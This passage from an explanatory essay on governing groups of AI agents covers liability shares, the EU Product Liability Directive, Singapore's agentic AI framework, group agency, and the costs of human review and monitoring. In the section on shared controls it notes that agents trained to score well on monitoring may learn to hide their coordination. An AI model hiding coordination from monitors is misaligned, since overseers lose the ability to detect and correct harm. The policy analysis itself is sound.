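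Suppose three companies' agents together cost a customer €90,000, and a court assigns the companies 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the blame. If each company owes only its own share and the first is bankrupt, the customer recovers €45,000 (€27,000 + €18,000). Under joint and several liability, the customer can claim the full €90,000 from either of the other two, and that company bears the risk that the bankrupt one can't repay it. Srinivasan also suggests presuming that the developer of the agent that assembled the team is mainly responsible. That developer has the most influence over which partners its agent can choose, though a small firm might be unable to insure itself against all of them.

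The EU has already moved in this direction with its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and provides for joint and several liability. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. But the directive only compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not cover a restaurant's lost business on an empty evening. Claimants must also prove a defect, which is difficult when every agent worked as designed.

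Liability is most useful when agents form a chain, one victim suffers a large loss and good records exist. It does little about small losses spread over a whole town when no agent assembled the group of agents and nobody has lost enough to sue.

### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

In January 2026, Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Srinivasan describes as the first government framework specifically for agentic systems. It is voluntary guidance in four parts for organisations that deploy agents. Organisations should assess the risks in advance and limit an agent's autonomy, tools and access to data. They should make particular people accountable and decide which actions need human approval. They should use technical controls throughout an agent's life, including tests before release and monitoring afterwards. They should also tell users what an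 agent can do and train them to use it responsibly.

The framework does address groups of agents. It recommends testing agents together as well as individually, and giving each agent an identity that can be traced to someone accountable. A company can follow this advice for the agents it runs but not for agents run by others, so the framework is strongest in a singular setting, where one party runs every agent. A federated platform could make the advice a condition of membership. On the open internet, following it would make individual agents better and easier to trace, but would not give anyone authority over the other agents.

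### Treating a group as an agent

Some philosophers would instead hold the group itself responsible. Christian List, who helped to develop the theory of group agency, discusses its application to AI in an interview by Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*. List starts with the company, which the law treats as a person, so it can owe compensation even when no individual employee, manager or director is liable. List thinks this offers at least a template for dealing with harms that nobody can trace to a particular human.

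Not every group is an agent. List requires an agent to represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on its environment in pursuit of those goals. A crowd moving through a public square may form patterns that no one intended, but it has no goals of its own. A group can even outperform its members without being an agent. List describes a study of multiple-choice exams in which the most common answer in a class did much better than the average student, although the students worked separately and had no shared intention.

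The restaurant assistants don't meet these conditions, so they are only a crowd. The agents in the July 2026 incident came closer to meeting them, because they kept shared notes, divided up work and acted on other companies' systems. But most of them seem to have joined to get information for their own tasks, so it is unclear whether the group had a goal of its own or its members just had similar goals.

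Even a group that qualified would be hard to punish. List notes that courts can take a company's assets and asks what the equivalent would be for AI. A legislature could require an AI group to hold insurance or a reserve fund, but someone would have to set up and fund the group, and courts could usually already hold that person or company liable. Legal status could also make matters worse if owners used a poorly funded group to shield themselves from claims. Group agency is therefore more promising as a way to decide when a group needs its own assessment than as a replacement for its owners' liability. It helps least with harms like the empty restaurants, where the gap in responsibility is widest.

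### Objections to shared controls

Human review is an especially expensive shared control. If 1,000 agents each request ten approvals a day and each approval takes a minute, review takes 167 hours a day, or the full-time work of about 21 people. Reviewers may also start approving requests without reading them. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving human attention for actions that are unusual, irreversible or have serious effects. If those make up 2 per cent of requests, review takes less than three and a half hours a day. This saving depends on software that can recognise the dangerous 2 per cent, and when harm comes from interactions between agents, each action may look routine.

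A complete record of what agents do would also reveal where their users eat, travel and bank. Privacy techniques can reduce this intrusion. For example, an agent can prove that its user has enough money without disclosing the balance. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks shared patterns of fraud without sharing customers' data. But the less an overseer can see, the harder it is to notice a harm made up of many small actions. Monitoring can also fail if developers train agents to score well on it, because the agents may learn to hide their coordination instead of stopping it.

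Whoever can issue identities to agents or halt them can also exclude competitors. The Autorité de la concurrence found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 per cent of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. It warns that a dominant company or group of companies could impose its technical standards on others, and recommends that standards be open and developed transparently. Dividing the powers would also help. In finance, an exchange can halt trading, but a regulator supervises the exchange and courts can review the regulator's decisions.

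Concentration also helps regulators. If three companies supply most agents, an agreement among them could quickly give those agents identities and shutdown procedures. The agreement would not cover agents that people build from freely available models and run on their own computers, and those may include the ones that most need watching.

The last objection is that the evidence is limited. The Flash Crash and the German price rises involved much simpler programs in unusually fast or transparent markets. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that agents have not yet reshaped or taken over their shared infrastructure at scale, and the Autorité de la concurrence thinks it is too early to predict how the sector will develop. Rules written now could target the wrong dangers and entrench the companies that can afford to comply.

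This is a good reason to be cautious about strict liability presumptions or an internet-wide halt, but a weaker reason to delay identities, records and incident reports, which are easier to change later and would supply much of the missing evidence. Some preparation also has to come before the evidence is complete. For example, the Chicago exchange could pause trading within a second in 2010 only because it had installed the mechanism before anyone knew which programs would trigger it.
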